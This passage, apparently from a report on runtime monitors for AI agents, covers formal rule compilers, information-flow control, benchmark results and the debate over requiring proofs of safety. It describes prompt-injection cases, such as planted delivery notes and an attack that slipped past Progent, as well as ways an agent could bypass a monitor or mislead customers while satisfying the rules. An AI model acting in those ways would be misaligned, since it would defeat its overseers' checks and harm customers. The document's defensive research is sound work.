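Most organizations already have a written policy, and a language model can draft formal rules from it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often such drafts contain errors. Their compiler divides the policy into clauses and has a language model translate them five times. Ordinary code then compares each candidate rule with the list of tools and their arguments. The compiler keeps a candidate only if it appears in most of the five translations.

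The model produced 79 candidate rules for an airline policy and 53 for a retail policy. The checks repaired or rejected 37% and 13% of them, respectively, because they could not have worked. The retail policy's instruction to authenticate the user first became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the authentication tools, so no conversation could have proceeded. In the airline policy, a confirmation requirement covered eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so customers would have had to approve a check of their flight's status. Other rules depended on arguments that the tools did not have. A much larger model made two of these kinds of mistake. After the compiler merged duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

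A rule can also pass these checks and still be wrong. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should request it. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded runs of an agent with no monitor. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had completed their task. The shop could also test its own rules on old traces, with almost no effort.

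Missing rules are harder to find because there is nothing to replay. The compiled retail rules left out the clause about where refunds may go, which is roughly the shop's rule 2. Yu and colleagues also cite results for AgentSpec rules that a language model generated for robots and other embodied agents. Those rules had 96% precision but only 71% recall, which suggests omissions were a bigger problem than false alarms there too.

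People therefore still have to compare the rules with the policy clause by clause. He et al. did this for three benchmarks. Each took a few hours and produced 24 to 41 formulas, which is a modest amount of work for a shop. But they corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing their results, so even a careful first pass had left errors.

Progent can have a language model write rules for each user request instead. Yu and colleagues tested this on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in content the agent reads:

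| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, rules generated for each request | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, three rules from a written policy | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Nine of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved a request to pay a bill "like last month". The request does not name the recipient, so a rule derived from it could not exclude the attacker's account. A standing rule that limits payments to recipients the user named or had paid before can exclude it. The comparison may favour NOMOS, because AgentDojo has no written policy and Yu and colleagues wrote one themselves, then revised it after seeing how it affected harmless tasks. There were only 16 harmless tasks, so the difference in completion rates between the two systems could be due to chance.

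### The facts behind each decision

A monitor also needs reliable facts. If it accepted the agent's statement that a supervisor had approved a refund, a fraudster could get the agent to say so. NOMOS therefore takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. LEANGUARD takes them from the shop's database and a log of earlier events. It also ties each customer confirmation to one exact action, which the confirmation can authorise only once.

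Rules need a default for missing facts. Yu and colleagues distinguish between a rule that blocks a call until a condition holds and one that blocks it while a condition holds. If the payment method on an order is blank, "block until the method matches the order" blocks a refund, whereas "block while the method is known to differ" allows it. The first wording is safer for payments.

LEANGUARD turns such choices into a single decision. It allows a call if and only if

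(at least one permit applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurred).

For a $450 refund, the permit might cover `issue_refund`, and the requirements would be a matching approval and that the money goes back to the original payment method. If the order record can't be read, the error condition blocks the call.

The rules are programs in Lean, and Lean has checked a proof that the code evaluating them gives exactly the answer their temporal logic prescribes. Unlike a proof of the framework's own code, this proof covers only the decision. It assumes that every consequential call reaches the monitor and that the facts the monitor uses are accurate. The proof does not cover turning a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a language model did this and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

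### Effects on violations and task success

All three systems have results on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The systems used different models and counted violations differently, so the rows can't be used to rank them. Task success here includes tasks the agent completed while breaking a rule.

| System and domain | Model | Violations without and with it | Task success without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
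| NOMOS, airline | Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% and 2.6% of changes to records | 39.2% and 47.6% |
| NOMOS, retail | Gemma 4 26B | 30.8% and 6.9% of changes to records | 52.4% and 50.2% |
| LEANGUARD, three domains | Five Qwen models | At least 33 calls and none | 72.7% and 70.9% |
| Soteria, airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 and none | 64.0% and 88.0% |
| Soteria, retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 and none | 53.5% and 90.4% |

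The zero violation counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Sankar et al. and He et al. counted violations of the same rules that their monitors enforced, so any working monitor would score zero. Sankar et al. also had a language model judge the runs against the benchmark's original policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without LEANGUARD and 6.5% of runs with both LEANGUARD and its explanations of refusals. Some flags were the judge's mistakes, and others concerned requirements missing from the formal rules.

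The 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 unguarded runs (2%). LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls in the guarded runs, but about a third of these did not fit the tools' interface.

Yu and colleagues scored NOMOS against a separate, hand-written set of rules, which makes their result more informative. The monitor missed 43 violations, 42 of them because rules were missing or incomplete. The other was a call that the live monitor allowed but the rules refused on replay. Proving that the monitor evaluates its rules correctly could have prevented at most that one. A team with a limited budget would therefore probably gain more from reviewing the rules than from proving the evaluator correct.

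The size of the improvement depends partly on how the policy is read. Many of the airline agents' violations were booking changes made without a fresh confirmation. If the policy allows one "yes" to cover several announced changes, the violation rate without NOMOS is 36.8% instead of 66.3%. The airline agent also made only 116 changes with NOMOS, compared with 353 without it.

Blocking calls did not generally make agents less useful. A forbidden change to a booking often makes the task fail anyway, and a refusal lets the agent try something better. NOMOS's gain on single runs of airline tasks could be due to chance, but its gains in completing the same task two, three or four times in a row were statistically significant. Kamath and colleagues found a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs that obeyed every rule rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share that completed the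 task while obeying them rose from 71.8% to 75.2%.

The message a monitor returns when it blocks a call also affects how well agents perform. When LEANGUARD returned only a notice that the call had not been run, task success fell to 68.9%, and agents often tried the same call again. When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 and task success rose to 70.9%.

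Lean can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. In a replay of LEANGUARD's refusals, it found one for 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of a wrong argument. In 64 cases the repair sent a refund to the original payment method, the correction needed in the case of the $989.70 tablet. The agents never received these repairs. A customer who had asked for the money on her credit card would need to know about the change, so the corrected call should not run until she confirms it.

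Soteria's verified plans give an agent steps to follow after the monitor refuses a tool call, which may explain its large gains in task success. The monitor is still needed because the agent can depart from its plan. In an airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, 12 violations remained with verified plans alone, and none remained when the monitor was added. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from about $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, Opus completed 18.6% of tasks with Soteria and 30.2% without any safeguard, but it broke rules in many of the tasks it completed without one.

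He and colleagues also tested AgentSpec for comparison, and seven violations remained in Opus's 50 airline tasks. That result depends on how well they wrote the AgentSpec rules. Kekatos and colleagues point out that AgentSpec can express some rules about history, so a more thorough set of rules might have prevented more violations.

Rules make an agent less useful when ordinary work needs the actions they block. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of attacks that came directly from the user fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75%. The refund agent's main job is to change records, which a read-only policy would prevent.

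### Five general rules replayed over recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tried to avoid writing separate rules for every application. They wrote five general ones, each requiring an approval before a certain kind of action:

- deleting or cancelling something;
- switching off a protection;
- moving money;
- sending data out;
- operating or reconfiguring a device.

They used a monitor called MonPoly to check recorded runs from existing benchmarks against these rules. The AgentDojo runs came from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, so they are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against current agents. The runs can still show whether the rules separate harmful runs from harmless ones. STAC, the other main source, contains 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one.

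| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

The false-alarm rate is far too high for automatic blocking. A shop with 10,000 harmless runs a day would have about 2,900 of them blocked or flagged, more than a supervisor could review carefully.

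The recordings contained almost no approvals (none in AgentDojo and six in STAC), so the condition "approved earlier" was almost always false and the rules flagged nearly every action of a risky kind. A list of forbidden words would have done about as well. In the banking tasks, where both attackers and customers move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The logic was not at fault, since three monitors, including one with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC chains.

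The rules recognised actions by words in the tool's name, such as "transfer" or "payment". `issue_refund` contains none of the listed words, so none of the five rules would have applied to the refund agent's payments. This is easy to fix once someone notices it, but a general rule set needs checking against each shop's tools.

Timing also limits what such rules could prevent. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the rules flagged some action before the final harmful call. In another 17.7% they flagged only that call, and in the rest they flagged nothing. Because the study was a replay, it could not show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

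More specific rules were more accurate. One rule flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's records. Compared with a rule that flagged every transfer, it reduced false alarms on the banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. These false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless GPT-4o runs. Across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not add any, because it flags only transfers that the broader rule also flags.

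The five general rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones in R-Judge, a third collection. Most of the harm in R-Judge came from what the agent said, such as bad advice or false information, which rules about actions cannot detect.

### What a trace would have to record

None of the three collections records real times, so Kekatos and colleagues could test time limits only on logs they had written themselves. They propose that each event in a trace should have twelve fields. For the armchair refund, these might contain:

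| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 7 October 2026, 14:05 |
| `actor` | Refund agent |
| `tool` | `issue_refund` |
| `action` | Payment |
| `object` | Order 7314 |
| `recipient` | Visa card on the order |
| `source` | Result of `read_order` |
| `approval_id` | The supervisor's approval of $450 |
| `session_id` | This customer's conversation |
| `state_before` | $0 refunded |
| `state_after` | $450 refunded |
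| `trust_domain` | Shop's order database |

The approval field would let a monitor check rule 1, and the recipient and source fields would help it check rule 2. The state fields would show the total already refunded. Most of this information is available when the framework runs the tool, so recording it should add little overhead.

But an approval field stays empty if nobody has a chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction and never speaks again. Agents in τ-bench are instructed to obtain confirmation before changing records, and the user gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot show how many attacks the rules would catch. A collection with both user approvals and labelled attacks would be a much better test.

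### Tracking where data came from

The rule about unknown recipients depends on where an account number came from, so it is only as reliable as the records it uses. If an attacker can write text that the monitor mistakes for an account record, the monitor will treat the attacker's account as a known recipient. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by trusting a recipient only if it came back in response to a lookup that the agent had actually made. In their tests, the fix did not reduce detection or increase false alarms. It would not help against an attacker who controlled the system that answers the lookup.

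Information-flow control applies the same idea more widely, by following data from where it enters a system to where it leaves. The monitor of Palumbo and colleagues, FORGE, records which messages and tool results each event may depend on. Its rules are in Datalog, a logical language from database research in which `:-` means "if". The shop's rule 3, that customer data goes only to that customer, could look like this:

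```
HasData(e, c) :- RecordOf(e, c).
HasData(e, c) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasData(d, c).
Deny(e) :- Email(e, to), HasData(e, c), not AddressOf(c, to).
```

An event contains customer *c*'s data if it is a record of *c*, or if it depends on another event that contains *c*'s data. The monitor blocks any email that contains data about anyone other than the recipient. Suppose a fraudster writes a delivery note that causes the agent to open another customer's order and email the details to the fraudster. The monitor blocks the email because it depends on that customer's order and is addressed to someone else, even if neither the model nor the monitor detects that the note is an attack.

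FORGE's guarantee, like LEANGUARD's, assumes that every action passes through the check and that the facts the check uses are accurate. For FORGE, those facts include the recorded dependencies. An agent that opened its own network connection outside the code FORGE monitors would escape the check.

The method can also block harmless tool calls. FORGE cannot determine which parts of a conversation influenced a model's output, so it treats all of them as influences. If the refund agent opened the wrong customer's order, the rule above would block every later email in that conversation, even one that contained nothing from that order.

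Palumbo and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. All four versions of the agent repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence in itself:

| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Only tools that a model judged necessary | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |
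| FORGE, rules for individual actions | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The strict rules forbid any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content, which blocks much of its normal work. The rules for individual actions depend instead on whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. They recovered more than half of the task completion lost under the strict rules, while letting through only slightly more attacks. Choosing the tools in advance reduced task completion even less, but it let through more than three times as many attacks and has no comparable guarantee.

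On τ²-bench, three frontier models completed an average of 81.5% of tasks with FORGE and 74.7% without it. FORGE's rules matched the work in this test because they came from the airline's own policy. The median check took less than a millisecond.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, sets the agent's plan from the user's request before untrusted data can influence it. Text that arrives later can supply a value, such as a date or an address, but cannot add a step. Labels on each value also restrict where it may go. If a customer asks when her order will arrive, the plan might be to read the order and answer her. A note from a fraudster cannot make the agent send an email, because the plan contains no such step.

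Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL stopped every attack for some models. It reduced task completion by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model, and from 84% to 77% in its best-known configuration. It is difficult to run an agent this way if it must decide what to do based on what it reads, because the plan must allow for every case in advance.

The refund agent suits this kind of control fairly well. The correct card and email address are in the shop's database, so a rule can require them without relying on anything a customer has written. The shop could also make `read_order` return only the logged-in customer's orders. The agent would then have no other customer's data to leak, and the monitor would seldom need to block an email.

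## Arguments for and against requiring proof

Formal rules suit the refund agent because it has only three tools and the shop's database holds most of the relevant facts. Researchers disagree about whether a company should have to prove that an agent obeys such rules before deploying it.

### The argument for proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to meet very strict safety standards, and argue that equally dangerous AI systems should too. Applied to agents, their argument runs roughly like this:

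1. Some of an agent's actions can cause severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. Tests and reviewers limit the failure rate only for cases like those sampled.
3. Agents and attackers change, so later cases may not be like those sampled.
4. Before allowing an action that could cause severe and permanent harm, a company needs good grounds for confidence about the cases it has not sampled.

Therefore, for such actions, only a guarantee that covers every behaviour is enough.

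Some of the evidence for requiring proof is historical. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. The bridge example supports using theory as well as trial and error, but it is weaker support for proof. As Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, structural engineers' models estimate how likely a bridge is to fail but don't guarantee that it will stand.

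The approach that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what the modellers are unsure about.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks the system against the specification, according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

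The PocketFlow proof stops at the tool interface, so an equivalent proof for the shop could show only that every payment request names the right card. A guarantee that includes a world model could in principle also cover what happens next, such as whether the customer receives her money.

Dalrymple and colleagues are less strict than the conclusion above suggests. They accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure as a guarantee, and they recommend using several layers of protection and continuing to invest in testing. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, claims only that the approach deserves serious investment (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025).

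Steve Omohundro, another co-author, goes further in a comment on Ammann's post. He argues that a complex system without a safety proof is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit its flaws. He proposes that the AI system supply a proof with each proposed action, and that a simple program, the "gatekeeper", check the proof before letting the action through. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so the gatekeeper can stay simple however complicated the AI system becomes.

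### The argument for operational practice

The opposing argument also has several premises:

1. The right comparison is with what people would realistically do otherwise, not with a perfect safeguard.
2. Imperfect checks reduce harm now.
3. Proofs cover few of the harms that agents can cause, and the restrictions they depend on make agents less capable.

Therefore, companies should improve their layers of ordinary checks rather than wait for proof.

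Anthropic's case for auto mode relies on the first two premises, although Anthropic is not arguing against proof. Developers who tire of permission prompts can use a sandbox, which Anthropic describes as safe but laborious because each new capability needs configuring. They can also turn off permission checks, which is unsafe in most situations. Anthropic calls auto mode a "middle path" that carries less risk than turning the checks off.

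The company does not extend this argument to the most dangerous actions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites the company's warning that people should still carefully check changes to critical infrastructure themselves. The argument for proof is most persuasive in these cases.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, defends a mixture of methods in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much for it. In his view, a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time listing what could go wrong and working out why it would or wouldn't happen.

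Some engineers support automated checks because of their experience with them. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer story, Martin Emde says auto mode gave his team a safer balance between speed and control. About 10% of the team's session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contain a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms could produce the same figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic reported in March, a session of 25 harmless actions would have nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one block.

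### What human oversight costs

Human oversight is expensive as well as unreliable. For a customer service agent in banking, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight often accounts for 70% to 75% of variable running costs, compared with 20% to 25% for the model's tokens. When banks use agents to take on new customers, McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of runs.

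These figures exclude fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, so oversight's share of the total cost is lower. McKinsey bases the figures on its own analysis and does not explain how it calculated them. They are best read as a rough estimate for one kind of work.

Even so, a company with costs like these has a strong reason to review less. If oversight makes up 72% of variable costs, halving it cuts those costs by 36%. Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, cites McKinsey's figure in a letter in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He argues that banks should concentrate human review where the value at risk is high or the action is hard to reverse. A large transfer to a new recipient may need a person's judgement, while assembling documents may not. He adds that the industry still needs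 evidence on where review catches serious problems.

Cost can also be an argument for proof. Dalrymple and colleagues expect much of the expense to come from writing specifications and developing verification methods, which companies could then reuse, while testers have to repeat their evaluations for each new system. If the shop proved rule 2, its supervisor could stop comparing payment methods, even after a model update, but she would still have to judge whether the armchair was really torn.

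An agent can be economic even when its oversight is expensive. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the agents, yet the cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

### Whether severe harm requires proof

Some actions are irreversible, such as sending an email that tells a violent former husband where a customer lives. Companies can make many other actions reversible, and a proof can help. Ammann describes a design in which a capable but unverified controller runs a system only while a simple backup could still return it to safety. The proof has to show that recovery is possible over the next couple of steps, not that every decision is right.

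If the shop held refunds for an hour, it could also prove that no code path sends one sooner. This guarantee would cover even refunds that no program can judge as right or wrong, but someone would still have to catch a mistaken refund within the hour.

The premise about sampling is hard to dispute. Ji and colleagues found a far higher miss rate for auto mode than Anthropic did, largely because they chose ambiguous requests. But a reviewer blocks actions in live use, and it may prevent most of the harm even if nobody knows its exact miss rate. This is a reason to keep the reviewer where harm could be severe, but not to rely on it alone.

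The conditions that a proof depends on change, just as agents and attackers do. A proof that still holds with a new AI model may no longer apply after the shop adds a tool or changes its payment provider. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trusted backup ready to take over.

In another comment on Ammann's post, evidently by Hatfield-Dodds, the writer calls such monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and the monitor checks whether they still hold. But the deployed system's safety then depends partly on the monitor, so someone has to measure how often it misses a problem.

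The conclusion that only a guarantee is enough is weaker than the premises. A company can also decline to give the agent a dangerous tool, which may be cheaper than proving that the agent uses it safely. And a guarantee may not be enough if the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

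(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

Suppose each refund conversation is one step, *ε* is one in 100,000, and the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day. After thirty days *n* is 300,000, and the formula guarantees only a 5% chance of a month without a violation. The real chance could be much higher, since an error in the model need not cause a bad refund. The shop would also have to justify its value of *ε*. If it did so by counting conversations in which the world model made no error, it would need about 300,000 of them, as many as testing the agent directly would take.

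A good reason to prove narrow claims where possible is that their proofs rely on fewer facts about the world. For example, proving that each payment request names the right card relies on far fewer facts than proving that no customer will come to harm.

### Modelling the physical and social world

Dickson argues that mathematicians can prove things about symbols and rules but not about the physical world. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but the result did not cover a short circuit in the computer or the landing itself. According to figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. If verification removed all the software risk and nothing else changed, the failure rate would fall from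 about 50% to about 40%, which is a substantial benefit but far from a guarantee of a safe landing.

Proof is harder in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could verify that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating the whole body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

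The defenders answer that a model can support a proof if it is *sound*, meaning that whatever really happens is among the possibilities it allows. It does not have to be exact. If safety requires only that a temperature stay below 50 degrees, the model needs only enough precision to show that it will. For viruses, Ammann proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, without predicting the illness. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies and miss other routes to harm that Dickson mentions, such as someone inserting the sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

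Omohundro makes a more modest proposal, in which a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences on an approved list and a proof would show that nobody can bypass the list. That seems much more achievable, but a biosafety board would still have to decide which sequences are safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling a range of possible human behaviours rather than predicting what each person will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the range. This works well when safety doesn't depend on the person's choice, but badly for a chatbot, because a recipient may do almost anything with an answer. Dickson points out that someone could post it online or put it in a political speech, so the modellers would not even know whose beliefs to include.

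Ammann largely concedes this point. She thinks the approach is unpromising for chatbots and for problems that depend on how individuals behave. She thinks it suits areas with a solid scientific basis, such as managing electricity grids and supply chains.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is not convincing, because a safety proof has to account for every plan, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one that works. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that nobody can read or check.

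A stronger argument for requiring proof is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Auditors can then challenge those assumptions, although stating them does not make them true.

### Why tool-call rules miss rule 4

Rule 4 forbids misleading the customer. The agent can lie about the finance department or honestly refuse the request, with the same tool calls, arguments and shop records in both cases. A rule based only on those calls and records can't distinguish the two replies, so it must either allow the lie or block the honest refusal.

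The *specification gap* is the difference between what a specification says and what people meant by it. Extending the rule to the text of messages does not close this gap. The shop could forbid the agent from mentioning the finance department unless a finance ticket exists, but the agent could say "someone is looking into it" instead. It could also open a ticket that nobody will read and then mention it truthfully. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once it becomes a target.

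Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a chatbot that must not give harmful advice. Harm could be defined by its results, which requires a detailed world model, or by what the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, which requires a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. Researchers have no such method for systems whose inner workings they cannot interpret. Both difficulties apply to rule 4. The shop would have to predict what the customer will think after reading the message, or establish what the agent took to be true when writing it.

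Dalrymple and colleagues consider using a neural network for the part of the specification that nobody can write in logic. The shop could train a classifier to recognise misleading messages and prove that the agent sends nothing the classifier rejects. But if the classifier misses 10% of misleading messages, the agent can send those without violating the specification.

A stricter solution is to let the agent send only templates filled in from the database, such as "We issued a refund of $340 on 3 October." The shop could prove that each sentence matches its records. But the agent could not answer unusual questions, and a true sentence could still mislead by leaving something out.

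Even a well-chosen specification leaves out things that people want. One reader discussing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* on the Alignment Forum objected that most ways of satisfying a specification that rules out catastrophe might still be highly undesirable. The shop's rules have a small version of this problem, since an agent that never replies to anyone satisfies all four.

### What a proof can say about an approval

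Rule 1 looks easier because approval is a definite event. In the logical version of the rule, approved(7314, 450) is either true or false. But it is true whether the supervisor studied photographs of the torn armchair or clicked a second after the request appeared. A proof of rule 1 shows that an approval came before the refund, but not that anyone understood what they were approving. A careless supervisor can therefore approve a bad refund even though the proof is valid.

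The shop might instead want to prove that no unjustified refund above $200 goes out. If the world model lets the supervisor approve or reject anything, the claim is false in the model, because she might approve an unjustified refund. To prove the claim, the modellers would have to assume she never does. That assumption would be hard to defend, because Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

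The modellers could assume instead that the supervisor misses at most, say, 40% of bad requests, and calculate a limit on how many get through. The calculation might be exact, but the 40% would have to come from tests on people. Those tests would again cover only the sampled cases, and the rate might change as she grew tired or learned to trust the agent.

A proof can still improve oversight. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. A proof can largely establish one of them, causal power, by showing that a rejection always stops the payment. It can establish part of another, epistemic access, by showing that the screen displayed the original payment method beside the proposed one. The shop could also prove that two different accounts approved the refund, or that at least ten seconds passed before the click. But none of these proofs would establish that either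 person paid attention or wanted to reduce the risk.

Omohundro's approved list has the same limit, because a proof that a machine makes only listed DNA sequences doesn't show how carefully the board examined those sequences.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety. *The Verification Gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Rice's theorem of 1953 among other results and concludes that universal verification of general-purpose AI is impossible. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

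In the refund agent example, no checker can determine for every program whether it will ever send a refund to the wrong card. Suppose one could. We could then take any program that has nothing to do with refunds and add a final line that sends a refund to the wrong card. The new program would break the rule if and only if the original program finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

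The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. People can still verify a particular program, especially one its developers kept simple for that purpose. A verifier may also return "not proved", and the shop can then rewrite its payment check until the proof succeeds. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can fully control a self-improving superintelligence, but accepts that people can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code. The shop's payment check is much more like the tic-tac-toe program than like a self-improving superintelligence.

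Rice's theorem matters more for a tool that runs any command, because the agent can use it to run any program it writes, and no checker can correctly predict the effects of every program. A developer can restrict the commands, run them in a temporary copy of the system to see what they do, or accept that the checker will sometimes block harmless commands.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) presents a newer impossibility result. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy as one string *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for "the output complies with the policy".

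His theorem covers any proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. Once *n* is large enough, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form

*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the system can prove such a statement for arbitrarily large *n*.
2. Write a program that goes through the system's proofs until it finds one, and then prints the *x* it mentions.
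3. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus enough digits to write down *n*, so for large *n* its length is much less than *n*.
4. The program prints *x*, so *K*(*x*) is less than *n*, which contradicts the statement that the system proved.

The theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. The system cannot prove that *x* is very complex, but *P*(*x*) on its own may be easy to prove. Suppose an order's notes contain a million random digits, and the refund request names the payment method on the order. A program can compare the two payment methods and ignore the notes. The same is true of any rule that a program can decide from the recorded case, including rules 1 and 2.

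Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each action, much as Omohundro does. The design is reasonable, but it is in tension with Hasan's conclusion, because a proof system that could not certify some compliant actions could not supply proofs for them either.

The size of language models is a more practical obstacle. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Omohundro agrees that verifying transformers, the networks behind current language models, is unlikely to be practical. For that reason, he proposes verifying the gatekeeper instead, so this objection does not apply to his proposal or to a proof of the shop's payment check.

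### How far the operational argument goes

Imperfect checks can reduce harm substantially, but what remains may still be too much. Willison noted that auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. If a reviewer with that miss rate faced ten misdirected refunds and ten emails revealing a hidden address each year, it would let through about one of each. The shop could afford the refund, but the email could lead to a customer's death.

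The claim that proofs cover few harms is truer of a coding agent with a general command tool than of the refund agent.

The effect on capability also varies, since FORGE reduced task completion with strict general rules but raised it with rules from an airline's own policy. Hatfield-Dodds argues that conventional software, verified or not, will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. This is a good objection to replacing the language model with verified software, but a much weaker objection to checking the model's tool calls, because the model still performs the task.

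Comparing a safeguard with the realistic alternative is sensible, but the result depends on which alternative a company uses for the comparison. Anthropic compares auto mode with developers who approve nearly everything or turn the prompts off, and many developers do work that way. The shop can check the payment method on a refund with a few lines of code that compare the proposed card with the one on the order, which is better than relying on an inattentive supervisor or an automated reviewer. It has no such code for deciding whether an email is misleading, so it has to choose between imperfect reviewers for that task.

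## Assurance cases

By this point the shop has proofs for some of its rules, test results for others and little more than judgement for the rest. Someone still has to decide whether all this is enough to let the agent handle real refunds. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has five parts:

- The *top claim* is what the shop wants to establish, for example that its refund agent is safe enough to use.
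- *Sub-claims* divide the top claim into smaller ones, such as "every refund goes to the original payment method".
- *Evidence* supports a sub-claim. Here it might be a proof that Dafny has accepted.
- The *argument* explains why the evidence is enough. For this sub-claim, the proof covers every call to the payment code, and no money can leave the shop any other way.
- *Defeaters* are doubts that would defeat the claim if they turned out to be true. For example, the agent might find the payment service's password and send money directly.

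Whoever writes the case has to answer each defeater or admit that it is still open.

Engineers often call such a document a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the practice to safety-critical industries and say the debate about using it for the most capable AI systems is at an early stage. Britain has required operators of offshore oil platforms to submit safety cases since the early 1990s, following a fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. A safety case does not prevent accidents by itself. After a Nimrod military aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case.

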